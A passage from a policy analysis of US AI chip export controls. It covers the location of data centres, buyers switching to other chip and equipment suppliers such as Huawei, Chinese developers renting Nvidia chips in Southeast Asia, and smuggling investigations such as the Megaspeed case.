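| Political trust | Hardly, because companies and US officials often trust the same countries |

### What would have happened without the rules

According to CSIS, the countries favoured by the AI Diffusion Rule already had most of the world's AI data-centre capacity before the rule came out, and companies planned about four times as much capacity in North America by 2027 as in either of the next two regions. A large American share today would have been expected even without tiers, so the presence of a data centre in a favoured country does not show that the rule's preference put it there.

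The supply of chips is limited, so a new cluster in one country usually means a smaller or later one elsewhere. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called chip production a "binding constraint" on the growth of AI computing in 2026.

Researchers could better estimate the effect of the rules by following a single operator across tiers. Oracle, for example, builds in the United States, in favoured countries and in Malaysia, and has the same access to capital and engineers everywhere. If it slowed its Malaysian projects after January 2025 but not its European ones, the rule would be a plausible cause. Researchers could also compare monthly chip imports before and after an announcement. A third method is to compare the Emirates, which received an exemption in July 2026, with Saudi Arabia, although the war with Iran affected both countries, perhaps differently.

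Even a careful comparison between countries can exaggerate the effect of a chip quota. Suppose an operator installs 100 megawatts a year in Malaysia and 200 in Norway, and then a quota makes it move 40 megawatts from Malaysia to Norway. Malaysia falls to 60 and Norway rises to 240. A researcher who treats Norway as unaffected would add its gain of 40 to Malaysia's loss of 40 and report an effect of 80, twice the true number. This error is likely whenever chips are scarce, because the chips that one country loses go to the other. Tracking the operator's worldwide total would reveal the error.

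No published study appears to have made any of these comparisons for AI data centres. Epoch AI's import data should now make the monthly comparison possible, at least for countries with reliable customs records. Malaysia's records are doubtful because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Developments in Johor suggest that the quotas would have mattered. CoreWeave's 42-megawatt building in Norway has about as much computing power as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all uncertified buyers in Malaysia combined until the end of 2027. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor has 473 megawatts and was the fifth largest in the world on Epoch AI's autumn 2026 list. With similar chips, it would have more than eleven times the computing power of the Norwegian building. Under the rule, DayOne would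 have needed certification or a far smaller site. It is unknown where its customers would have gone instead, and some were in Malaysia only because of earlier controls on China.

### How much frontier training has left the United States

Very little, on the public evidence. The five largest AI data centres in the world by IT power are all American:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents |
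|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These figures from Epoch AI measure capacity, which companies use to serve customers as well as to train models. But frontier training needs very large clusters in one place, and American developers have their largest clusters in the United States.

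Epoch AI also lists OpenAI as a "speculative" user of CoreWeave's site in Norway. Epoch AI thinks that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At its theoretical 8-bit peak, the Norwegian building could perform 10^26 operations in about 11.5 days, so its size does not rule out a serious training run. The Abilene site could do the same in just under 14 hours, so a developer with both would be more likely to use Norway for experiments, smaller models or European customers.

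According to customs data, about 18 per cent of AI compute is outside the United States and China. It is shared by many users, including local companies, Chinese tenants and people using American chatbots, so training by American frontier developers can account for only part of it, probably a small part.

It is uncertain where AI development takes place, mainly because the site data omits more than half of the world's AI compute and secret contracts hide the users of some sites it includes. Most of the missing sites are probably small and so poorly suited to the largest training runs, but they could still host a lot of research and smaller training jobs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a dataset that splits each leading developer's compute into research, training and serving. Matching those figures to particular sites would show where each developer does this work.

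The work of running AI models for users has moved abroad much further than training has. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* finds that US companies operate nearly half, by value, of the non-US data centres it covers. Many of those sites serve users in their own regions.

Chip export rules explain little of why American developers train their models at home. For most of the period since 2022, these developers could have shipped any number of chips to Norway or Malaysia without a licence, yet they built their largest sites in the United States. Existing campuses, available power and the convenience of one legal system are more likely reasons. Fear of future restrictions may have played some part, especially in early 2025.

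Stargate UAE could be the first foreign site to change this. If it reaches its planned size, it will have roughly twice the computing power Abilene has now, and OpenAI could use it for either purpose.

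## Whether buyers turn to other chip and equipment suppliers

A buyer with restricted access to American chips can also switch suppliers without relocating. Economists have measured this response more often than the relocation of data centres because customs offices record trade in goods every month. Their evidence comes mainly from China, which is nearly banned from buying the best products, and is strongest for chipmaking machines. There is much less evidence that countries with partial access have turned to other AI chips.

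### Trade with China after the US controls

*Throwing sand in the chips*, by Bonnet and colleagues, is the broadest study of the trade effects. It uses data on monthly exports by the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia from January 2017 to August 2024. The data cover 32 customs codes: 17 for chipmaking equipment, 13 for chips and related components, and two for wafers, the thin discs on which factories print chips.

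The researchers matched these codes to four rounds of US controls, leaving out measures that blacklist individual companies. The rounds of June 2020 and August 2022 covered only chips, while those of October 2022 and November 2023 each covered 11 chip codes and five equipment codes.

Chinese demand also changed for other reasons, such as the pandemic, so simply comparing trade before and after each round would mislead. Bonnet and colleagues therefore used a triple-difference design, which compares exports of controlled products to China with those of uncontrolled semiconductor products, and then makes the same comparison for other destinations.

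Suppose a country's exports of controlled machines to China grow by 80 per cent, while its exports of uncontrolled products there grow by 20 per cent. Exports of controlled machines have then grown by a factor of 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5 relative to uncontrolled products. In other markets, the country's exports of the same machines grow by 32 per cent and those of uncontrolled products by 10 per cent, a factor of 1.2. The estimated effect of the US controls is a 25 per cent increase in the country's exports of controlled machines to China (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25). The method assumes that the two factors would have been equal without the controls.

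The researchers estimated the effect in two ways. One includes months without trade and gives more weight to large flows. The other uses only months with trade and measures proportional changes, so small flows count as much as large ones.

| Exports of controlled products to China | Including months without trade | Only months with trade |
|---|---|---|
| US chips | −21.6% | −36.1% |
| US equipment | No significant change | No significant change |
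| Equipment from the other six exporters | +66.2% | +22.7% |
| Chips from the other six exporters | No significant change | No significant change |

The smaller estimate for US chips is barely distinguishable from zero. The 66 per cent rise in equipment is much more certain and equals about $11.45 billion a year over the pre-control average.

The averages combine very different results for individual exporters. Equipment exports to China rose by 139 per cent from the EU, 94 per cent from Singapore and 65 per cent from Japan. Taiwan's equipment exports fell by about 38 per cent and its chip exports by 26 per cent. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to Taiwan's close ties with the American industry, which make its companies especially responsive to US rules. The changes for South Korea and Malaysia were not significant.

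The equipment effect was small at first and grew after about eight months. It came to 28 per cent for the October 2022 round and 74 per cent for the November 2023 round. Chip exports from the other six rose by about 16 per cent in the month a control took effect, but ten months later they were about 36 per cent below the level the researchers would otherwise have expected. Other countries may have filled part of the gap for a few months, but not for longer.

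### The effect expressed as a tax

To make these numbers comparable with tariffs, Bonnet and colleagues asked what export tax would have changed trade by the same amount. They used the formula

τ = −(ΔX/X) / ε

where ΔX/X is the proportional change in exports and ε is the trade elasticity, the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 5, a common value for manufactured goods, the fall in US chip exports equals a tax of 21.6 / 5 = 4.3 per cent or 36.1 / 5 = 7.2 per cent. The rise in equipment exports from other countries equals a subsidy of between 4.5 and 13.2 per cent. (One passage of the study gives 13 to 28 per cent, which does not match its own calculation.)

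The result depends heavily on the elasticity. If it is 3 instead of 5, the tax on US chips could be as high as 12 per cent. The formula is also a straight-line approximation, which works poorly for large changes. If the elasticity stays at 5 at every price, a price cut of slightly less than 10 per cent would raise equipment exports by 66 per cent.

A tax of 4 to 7 per cent seems mild because it is an average over all the chips in the controlled categories, and the US government blocked only the most powerful ones. For a Chinese developer who needed H100s, the controls worked much more like a prohibition, so the average is a poor guide to that developer's choices.

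### Replacement or extra buying

Equipment exports may have risen partly because Chinese factories were buying more machines overall, and not only because they switched suppliers. If they had simply replaced American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones, American equipment sales would have fallen, but Bonnet and colleagues found no significant fall. China's total equipment imports nearly doubled in the year to December 2023. The Chinese state was financing new factories, and buyers had reason to stock up before the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls. American makers did lose market share in China, so some factories probably also switched suppliers.

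The estimated effect on equipment also shrinks, from 66 per cent to about 37, when the researchers allow for changes in Chinese demand by comparing only closely related products sold to China in the same month.

The study is even less informative about AI chips. Its code for processors covers products ranging from data-centre chips to simple controllers, and some AI chips may be missing from the data. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, classes graphics processors under a code for computer parts, which is not among the study's 32 codes.

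The policy also differs from a tiered regime. Chinese factories lost access to certain American machines while capable Dutch and Japanese alternatives were still on sale. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, most middle-group buyers would have had little reason to change supplier because of the exception for small orders, and a company that needed a large cluster would have struggled to find another supplier.

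### An earlier study with different results

Hayakawa used a similar approach on data from January 2018 to September 2023. After the controls of October 2022, the number of processors that the United States exported to China fell by 56 per cent, and the value of its equipment exports fell by 63 per cent. Hayakawa found that Dutch equipment exports also fell, after allowing for a rush of orders in the spring of 2023, before the Dutch and Japanese controls began. Japanese equipment exports did not change significantly.

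The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Hayakawa's data cover a single equipment code and end before the November 2023 round, which had the largest effect in the later study. Hayakawa also removed the effect of changes in China's total demand for each product, so the estimates show how each exporter performed relative to others selling the same product there. If every supplier sold more machines to China, the increase would barely appear in Hayakawa's estimates but would appear in those of Bonnet and colleagues.

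Hayakawa's result for graphics processors is the most relevant to AI chips. In August 2022, the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Taiwan's exports to China under the code that includes graphics processors then rose significantly. Hayakawa attributes the rise to the A800 and H800, weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the limits and that TSMC made in Taiwan. By this account, Chinese buyers switched products but kept buying from the same American company.

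### Broken supplier links

Customs data do not show which companies stopped trading with each other. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) matched US blacklists with a database of supplier-customer links. It compared American companies that had a blacklisted Chinese customer with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China.

The affected suppliers dropped the blacklisted customers, as the law required. They also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese companies that were not on any list, probably because they feared these companies would resell the goods or be blacklisted themselves. Sellers of AI chips might be just as cautious with buyers in a middle tier and refuse orders that the rules allow.

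Over the next three years, the American suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent relative to similar companies. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value after the announcements.

The blacklisted Chinese companies adapted better. They formed new links with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. These findings are the clearest evidence that buyers switched suppliers, but they don't show whether the new goods were as good or as cheap, so they cannot establish how much the companies lost by switching.

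Huawei's experience shows how damaging the loss of American suppliers could be. The United States blacklisted the company in May 2019. *Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions* compares Huawei's smartphone sales in the United States and many European countries with those of other Chinese makers, and finds that Huawei's fell by 74.1 per cent. That figure reflects the loss of Google's apps as well as American components. Even so, a rich company with a large engineering staff could not quickly replace what it had lost.

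US controls also affected Japanese companies. Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura (2024), in *Supply Chain Decoupling*, found no clear sign in broad trade data that the US and Chinese economies were separating, but did find that particular US controls affected Japanese exports to China. Hayakawa and Ito, in *The Collateral Damage of US Export Control Regulations on Japanese Suppliers' Exports*, followed individual companies. According to their VoxEU column, they identified 17 major Japanese suppliers of Huawei, none of which exported the cutting-edge chips that US rules cover. These suppliers still cut exports to China in 2020, but unlike the American suppliers, they then found other buyers, selling more at home and elsewhere in Asia.

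### Chinese AI chips outside China

The biggest change of AI chip supplier has happened in China. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that the company's Ascend AI chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claim is based on Huawei's own figures, and the company admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. A shift from Nvidia to Huawei is plausible because the US government has blocked Nvidia's best products in China for four years.

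Huawei's business abroad is much smaller, and most reports of it describe plans:

- In June 2026, the company was considering Ascend chips for Latin America, as Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported.
- In July came reports of a first launch in South Korea before the end of the year, according to Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*.
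- In September, Huawei was exploring the markets in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).
- On 30 November, its cloud company began to rent out clusters of the newer Ascend 950 to customers overseas, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

The cloud service is the only one of these that customers could definitely buy by early December. Huawei says it can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. No figures for foreign customers are available yet.

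Malaysia has come closest to a large government purchase of Chinese AI chips. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the government was seriously evaluating Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit, or about $494 million, but had signed nothing. A deal would make Malaysia's government the first foreign one to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 Huawei AI servers, but the government withdrew the statement almost at once.

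Even a signed contract would be small compared with the American equipment already in the country. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of server and networking costs, the whole budget would buy about 19 megawatts of American hardware, or 4 per cent of the capacity of DayOne's Nusajaya site.

### What limits the supply

Huawei has trouble making enough chips. It cannot buy the best chipmaking machines or have its designs made at TSMC, and US controls since December 2024 have also restricted China's access to the stacked memory that AI processors need. In September 2026, Stan said the Ascend 950 was still in limited production. Huawei expects to sell the 950's successor, the 960, in 2027.

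Domestic demand also takes up most of Huawei's output. Kessler, of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. The Emirati partnership alone allows for two and a half times as many Nvidia chips a year, each more powerful than Huawei's. Kessler was defending US policy and had reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but Huawei's later domestic sales are consistent with his account.

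The pattern is similar in the wider chip trade. Bonnet and colleagues found that China's exports of controlled types of chip fell by about 18 per cent relative to similar products after the US controls, although its factories were producing more. They conclude that Chinese industry absorbed the extra output. Their categories consist mostly of ordinary chips, so this is only indirect evidence about AI chips.

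American law is another obstacle for foreign buyers. In May 2025, the US government warned that using the Ascend 910C anywhere in the world could breach its export regulations, because Huawei probably used American technology to make the chip. A government that bought Huawei chips because it could not get enough from Nvidia might then have even more trouble buying from Nvidia. The warning listed the 910 series as examples, so officials could take the same view of the 950. It is less clear how they would treat a foreign customer that only rents one.

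### Does restriction push partners towards Huawei?

Critics predicted that the AI Diffusion Rule would send middle-group countries to Chinese suppliers, but nobody can test this directly because the US government never enforced the quotas. The available evidence is against a rapid switch, since Huawei had few chips to spare and G42 moved away from Chinese suppliers.

The cases of 2026 also fit the prediction poorly. Malaysia could generally import Nvidia chips without a licence when it was considering the 910C, and South Korea, where Huawei planned its first launch, was in the favoured group under the 2025 rule. Existing limits on access cannot explain the interest in Huawei's chips in either country. A lower price, a shorter wait or the wish for a second supplier might explain it, and a buyer might want a second supplier even if it had never faced a quota.

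The critics' stronger argument is that the threat of future restrictions is enough to make a country look for alternatives. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that Washington has changed its policy repeatedly, and advises other governments against depending on AI systems they do not control. But it recommends diversifying among like-minded states, which would not necessarily lead buyers to Huawei. For now, buyers have few options outside the United States and China, and AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, has to follow the same export rules.

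The argument is also stronger over a longer period, because Huawei can use income from its protected home market to improve its chips and expand production. Once it has met Chinese demand, it will have more to sell abroad. The restriction on China could then do more to give Malaysia an alternative supplier than any restriction on Malaysia would.

### The satellite controls of 1999

Commercial satellites are a precedent for this slower effect. After two failed launches of American-built satellites on Chinese rockets, in 1995 and 1996, members of Congress accused the manufacturers of helping China improve its rockets while investigating the failures. Congress responded by putting commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons from March 1999. The rules also covered their components, so a European satellite with one controlled American part needed US permission to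 fly on a Chinese rocket.

Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed satellites without the controlled parts. The first, Apstar 6, went into orbit on a Chinese rocket in 2005. China also began exporting complete satellites and launched one for Nigeria in 2007 and one for Venezuela in 2008.

American manufacturers lost market share over the same period, although estimates differ widely. One often-quoted estimate has their share falling from about 83 per cent before 1999 to 50 per cent in 2008, and another has it falling from 73 per cent in 1995 to about 25 per cent in 2005. The estimates differ partly because they count different things, such as total revenue or exports. The world also orders only a few dozen large commercial satellites in a good year, so a few contracts can change the share by several percentage points.

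American manufacturers blamed the export rules for the loss. Others pointed out that the telecoms boom ended soon after 1999, that a weak euro made European satellites cheaper, and that European companies had merged into stronger competitors with government support. The satellites without American parts cannot explain much of the loss, since Thales Alenia built only a few. If the rules were the main cause, it was probably because licensing delays led ordinary customers to choose European suppliers.

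Designing satellites without American parts also turned out to be difficult. In 2013, the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports, including parts that ended up in the supposedly American-free satellites. Thales Alenia gave up the product line. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to ordinary export controls in 2014 but kept its ban on sales to China.

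The satellite precedent supports one of the critics' points, that customers will leave a supplier whose government makes ordering slow and uncertain. But European companies could already build complete satellites in 1999, so customers could switch immediately. A buyer of AI chips in 2026 can turn to Huawei, but its output is limited and its chips may bring legal trouble with Washington. Alternatives could improve faster for AI chips than they did for satellites, because the market is far larger and China is spending heavily to supply it.

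## Chinese developers' use of chips in third countries

Many Chinese AI companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips kept using Nvidia chips through other countries rather than settling for Huawei's. In offshore rental, the chips stay in a data centre abroad and the developer sends its code and data there. In illicit re-export, someone ships the chips onward to China.

Shipping an advanced chip to China without a licence has been an offence since October 2022. Chinese companies could still generally rent such chips lawfully in other countries until 19 November 2026, when the United States began to require a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

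### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion, a reply to a company's question about the rules, on grid and cloud computing. US export regulations cover goods, software and technology. The agency reasoned that a company selling computing time sends its customer none of these, so the regulations don't cover the service. Providers still had to obey the rules if they sent controlled software to a customer or knowingly helped a weapons programme.

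The opinion mattered far more after 2022, when the United States began to control exports of AI chips. A company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive an advanced chip even in Malaysia, but a Singaporean company without a Chinese parent did not need one and could rent the same chip to a Chinese customer. Chinese companies typically lease overseas data centres that non-Chinese companies own and operate, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a 2025 Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

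The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip rentals for training the most advanced models, but the government never enforced it. Some other restrictions did apply. For example, an exporter needed a licence if it knew the chips would train models for Chinese military intelligence. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover cloud services.

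### Training abroad after the H20 block

Until April 2025, Chinese developers could lawfully buy the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and train on it at home. The Trump administration then required a licence to export it there. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that offshore training had risen steadily since then, and that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, which developers outside China use widely, and ByteDance makes Doubao.

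A data-centre operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" because the best chips were available there and the arrangement was legal. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to requests for comment, so the account relies on people in the industry.

The H20 block probably sped up a practice that had already begun. ByteDance was renting servers with H100 chips in Malaysia by February 2025, two months before the block, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Developers had a reason to go abroad even while the H20 was on sale, because they could rent much more powerful chips there.

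Renting chips abroad does not suit every job. Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so a developer that customises a model with a Chinese client's records has to train it in China. Developers are also doing more of their inference (running finished models for users) on Chinese chips. Training large general models benefits most from Nvidia hardware, and the data for it is easier to send abroad.

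### ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia

The best-documented example of offshore rental is ByteDance's plan to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The Decoder's account makes it possible to follow the chips from seller to user:

1. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, obtains about 500 Nvidia computing systems with 72 chips each. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion.
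2. Aolani owns the chips. It says that its customers neither own them nor have claims over them. A group of investors, including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures, set up the company in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands.
3. A data centre in Malaysia houses the systems and supplies electricity and cooling. Reports do not name its owner.
4. ByteDance rents the computing power. It plans to use it for research and development outside China and to serve customers in other countries.

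Before the November 2026 rule, none of these steps needed a US licence. The chips went to a country where buyers without a Chinese parent could import them freely, and ByteDance received a service rather than the chips. An Nvidia spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the rules "by design" allow companies to build and operate clouds outside controlled countries.

By CSIS's conversion, 36,000 B200s have a total processing performance (TPP) of 1.3 billion, equal to about 82,000 H100s. That is 1.6 times the combined total the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all uncertified buyers in Malaysia until the end of 2027. At its theoretical peak, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. ByteDance would have enough computing power for a serious training run but much less than the leading American developers have. OpenAI's site in Abilene, for example, has roughly 12 times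 as much as ByteDance's cluster would.

The cluster may have been incomplete when the rules changed. Aolani (2026) announced in September that it would install 22,000 more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of just over 48,000. Its earlier projects would therefore account for about 26,000 chips, fewer than ByteDance's plan alone required. Aolani may have counted only part of that plan, or the companies may have scaled it back.

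ByteDance was also in talks to use more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. In 2024, the US government had required the Emirati company G42 to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to keep its access to American chips. Officials feared at the time that Chinese companies would gain access to restricted hardware through a third party, which no rule stopped them from doing in Malaysia.

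### Why this is trade deflection

ByteDance's case is an example of trade deflection, because the company got the Nvidia chips it wanted through a country that could import them when China could not. In trade diversion, it would have switched to a more expensive source.

Suppose a year of computing on Blackwell chips would cost ByteDance 1.00 in China if it could import them, and 1.08 in Malaysia, including Aolani's profit. The same work on domestic chips would cost 1.60. The US government intends its export rule to make ByteDance pay 1.60 or go without. Renting in Malaysia reduces the extra cost from 0.60 to 0.08.

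Part of the 0.08 is a transfer to Aolani, and the rest is the extra cost of doing the work in Malaysia. If the data centre would have been in China under equal access, that extra cost is a small case of investment diversion, a side effect of trade deflection. Switching to the domestic chips at 1.60 would be supplier diversion, so a government that closes the route through Malaysia pushes buyers towards its rivals' chips.

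Illicit re-export is also trade deflection, but smuggled chips add almost nothing to the transit country's economy, while rented chips need buildings, power and staff in the host country for years.

### What the host countries gain

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, Wen (2026) describes American and Chinese companies pledging billions across the region for land, electricity and access to its digital markets.

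Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's market for renting advanced American chips. A New York Times analysis, summarised by Faisal (2026) in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers built at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. American banks, hedge funds and state pension administrators had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with ties to China that build, supply or run such sites, while the US government was trying to limit this trade.

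Only part of the headline $100 billion investment stays in the host country. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking make up about two-thirds of the capital cost of an AI data centre, and a host country imports most of them. If the $100 billion includes equipment, perhaps a third of it pays for land, buildings and utility works. Local companies also earn money from operating the sites, and the government can tax them.

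The sites also need a great deal of power. *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Aolani has signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts in Malaysia, on top of about 80 committed in 2026. That would bring its planned capacity there to as much as 580 megawatts by 2027, which would consume roughly 4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at typical levels of use. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reports that Malaysia's data-centre boom is straining local resources. The letters of intent are not firm orders, and Chinese customers may now be unable to rent what Aolani planned to build.

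Host governments normally have no say in which models their tenants train or release. Officials in Johor can inspect a building, read its electricity meter and count its chips, and since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips onward. But the tenant controls the training data and the weights, and it can copy a finished model to another country over the network. The host can cut off power or revoke permits, but this would also hurt its own industry.

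A host country's income also depends on preferential treatment by the United States. The country can earn more from its power and land than other customers would pay only as long as Chinese companies cannot import the chips but can still rent them abroad. Washington can end this advantage by allowing more chip sales to China or by restricting rental.

### Megaspeed

The largest known investigation of possible illicit re-export concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips and was founded by Alice Huang in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report.

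The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department confirmed an outline of the case in a joint statement, saying that Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. Investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected the company in person and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation.

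In February 2025, Singapore opened its own inquiry into suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a blacklist that cuts companies off from American semiconductors (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Officials can list a company if they have reasonable grounds to think that it threatens US interests, so the listing does not prove that Megaspeed committed a crime. Five days later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. The chips should not have been in China, but Huang's link to the data centre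 does not establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

As of 1 December 2026, no charges or court filings against Megaspeed were public, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) on Public Trust Tracker, a website that collects records and press reports on such cases. The website also lists an allegation, made by unnamed officials to the New York Times, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

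House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department for records on whether Nvidia made that contact and whether someone halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The joint statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

Megaspeed and Aolani both bought large numbers of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to rent out. An honest rental company and one that planned to ship the chips to China would place similar orders with a chip seller. The difference appears only after delivery, when the chips either stay in the data centre or leave it, so US officials inspected Megaspeed in person.

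### DeepSeek and the prosecutions

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has trained its models mainly in China. People familiar with the company told the Financial Times that it had built a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans took effect, and that Huawei engineers worked at its headquarters in Hangzhou. In late 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was also training on thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled out of data centres in Southeast Asia.

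These accounts are compatible, since a company could use its old stock, smuggled chips and Huawei's products at the same time. The Decoder writes that the report confirmed Washington's fears about smuggling through the region, but a press report is weaker evidence than a conviction or a seizure.

| Case | Allegation | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | It sent restricted Nvidia chips to China | US and Singaporean investigations, inspection in June 2025, blacklisting in November 2026; no public charges |
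| DeepSeek | It trained on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips | A press report |
| Singapore arrests | People in Singapore helped to send chips through Malaysia to China | Nine arrests, reported by The Decoder |
| US prosecutions since January 2025 | Defendants smuggled semiconductors worth billions of dollars | Charges against 17 people in six investigations |

The US government's figures in the last row come from the joint statement, which counts charges and omits the number of defendants convicted. The statement also served to defend the Trump administration's enforcement record while Congress was criticising it.

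### Estimates of smuggled chips

In 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on incomplete evidence, such as scattered press reports. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. The two figures cover different periods and use different units, since Epoch AI counts one Blackwell chip as more than two H100s.

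ByteDance's planned cluster would cost about $69,000 per chip, including the rest of the hardware. At that price, Blackwell chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s, Epoch AI's median estimate, would be worth roughly $20 billion. Prosecutors have charged people with smuggling chips worth "billions". It is unclear from public records whether prosecutors have found only part of the trade or Epoch AI's median is too high.

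Trade statistics give another partial check. China recorded $3.2 billion more server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded as exports to China. If all of that gap were Blackwell systems at the same price, it would amount to about 46,000 chips, equivalent to 105,000 H100s, or a sixth of Epoch AI's median. But many of the servers may have been ordinary ones, and some of the gap may come from how the two countries record goods that pass through a port. The statistics also omit any chips that smugglers hid from Chinese customs or sent through other countries.

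If many chips were being illegally re-exported to China, estimates of where Chinese developers do their work would change. Smuggled chips add to computing power in China, whereas the chips developers rent add to computing power in Malaysia or Singapore. An analyst who misjudges smuggling will therefore also misjudge how much Chinese developers depend on other countries.

### Direct sales and the January 2026 rule

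If Chinese companies can buy good chips lawfully at home, they have less reason to rent or smuggle them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The B200 has more than twice the TPP of either.

Besides the cap on volume, which limits sales to half of what the maker ships to American customers, Mayer Brown lists several other conditions:

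- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export.
- The exporter must submit the customer's procedures for preventing forbidden parties from using the chips remotely.
- It must also identify any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A customer that sells AI services has to commit not to transfer model weights without disclosing it.

The US government was therefore asking about remote users in licence applications for China ten months before it restricted rental in third countries.

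A presidential proclamation added a 25 per cent tariff on chips of this class that enter the United States and are not for American use. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so the tariff applies to any that enter the United States for testing on their way to China. According to Mayer Brown, the measure implements President Trump's statement that 25 per cent of H200 sales to China would go to the United States.

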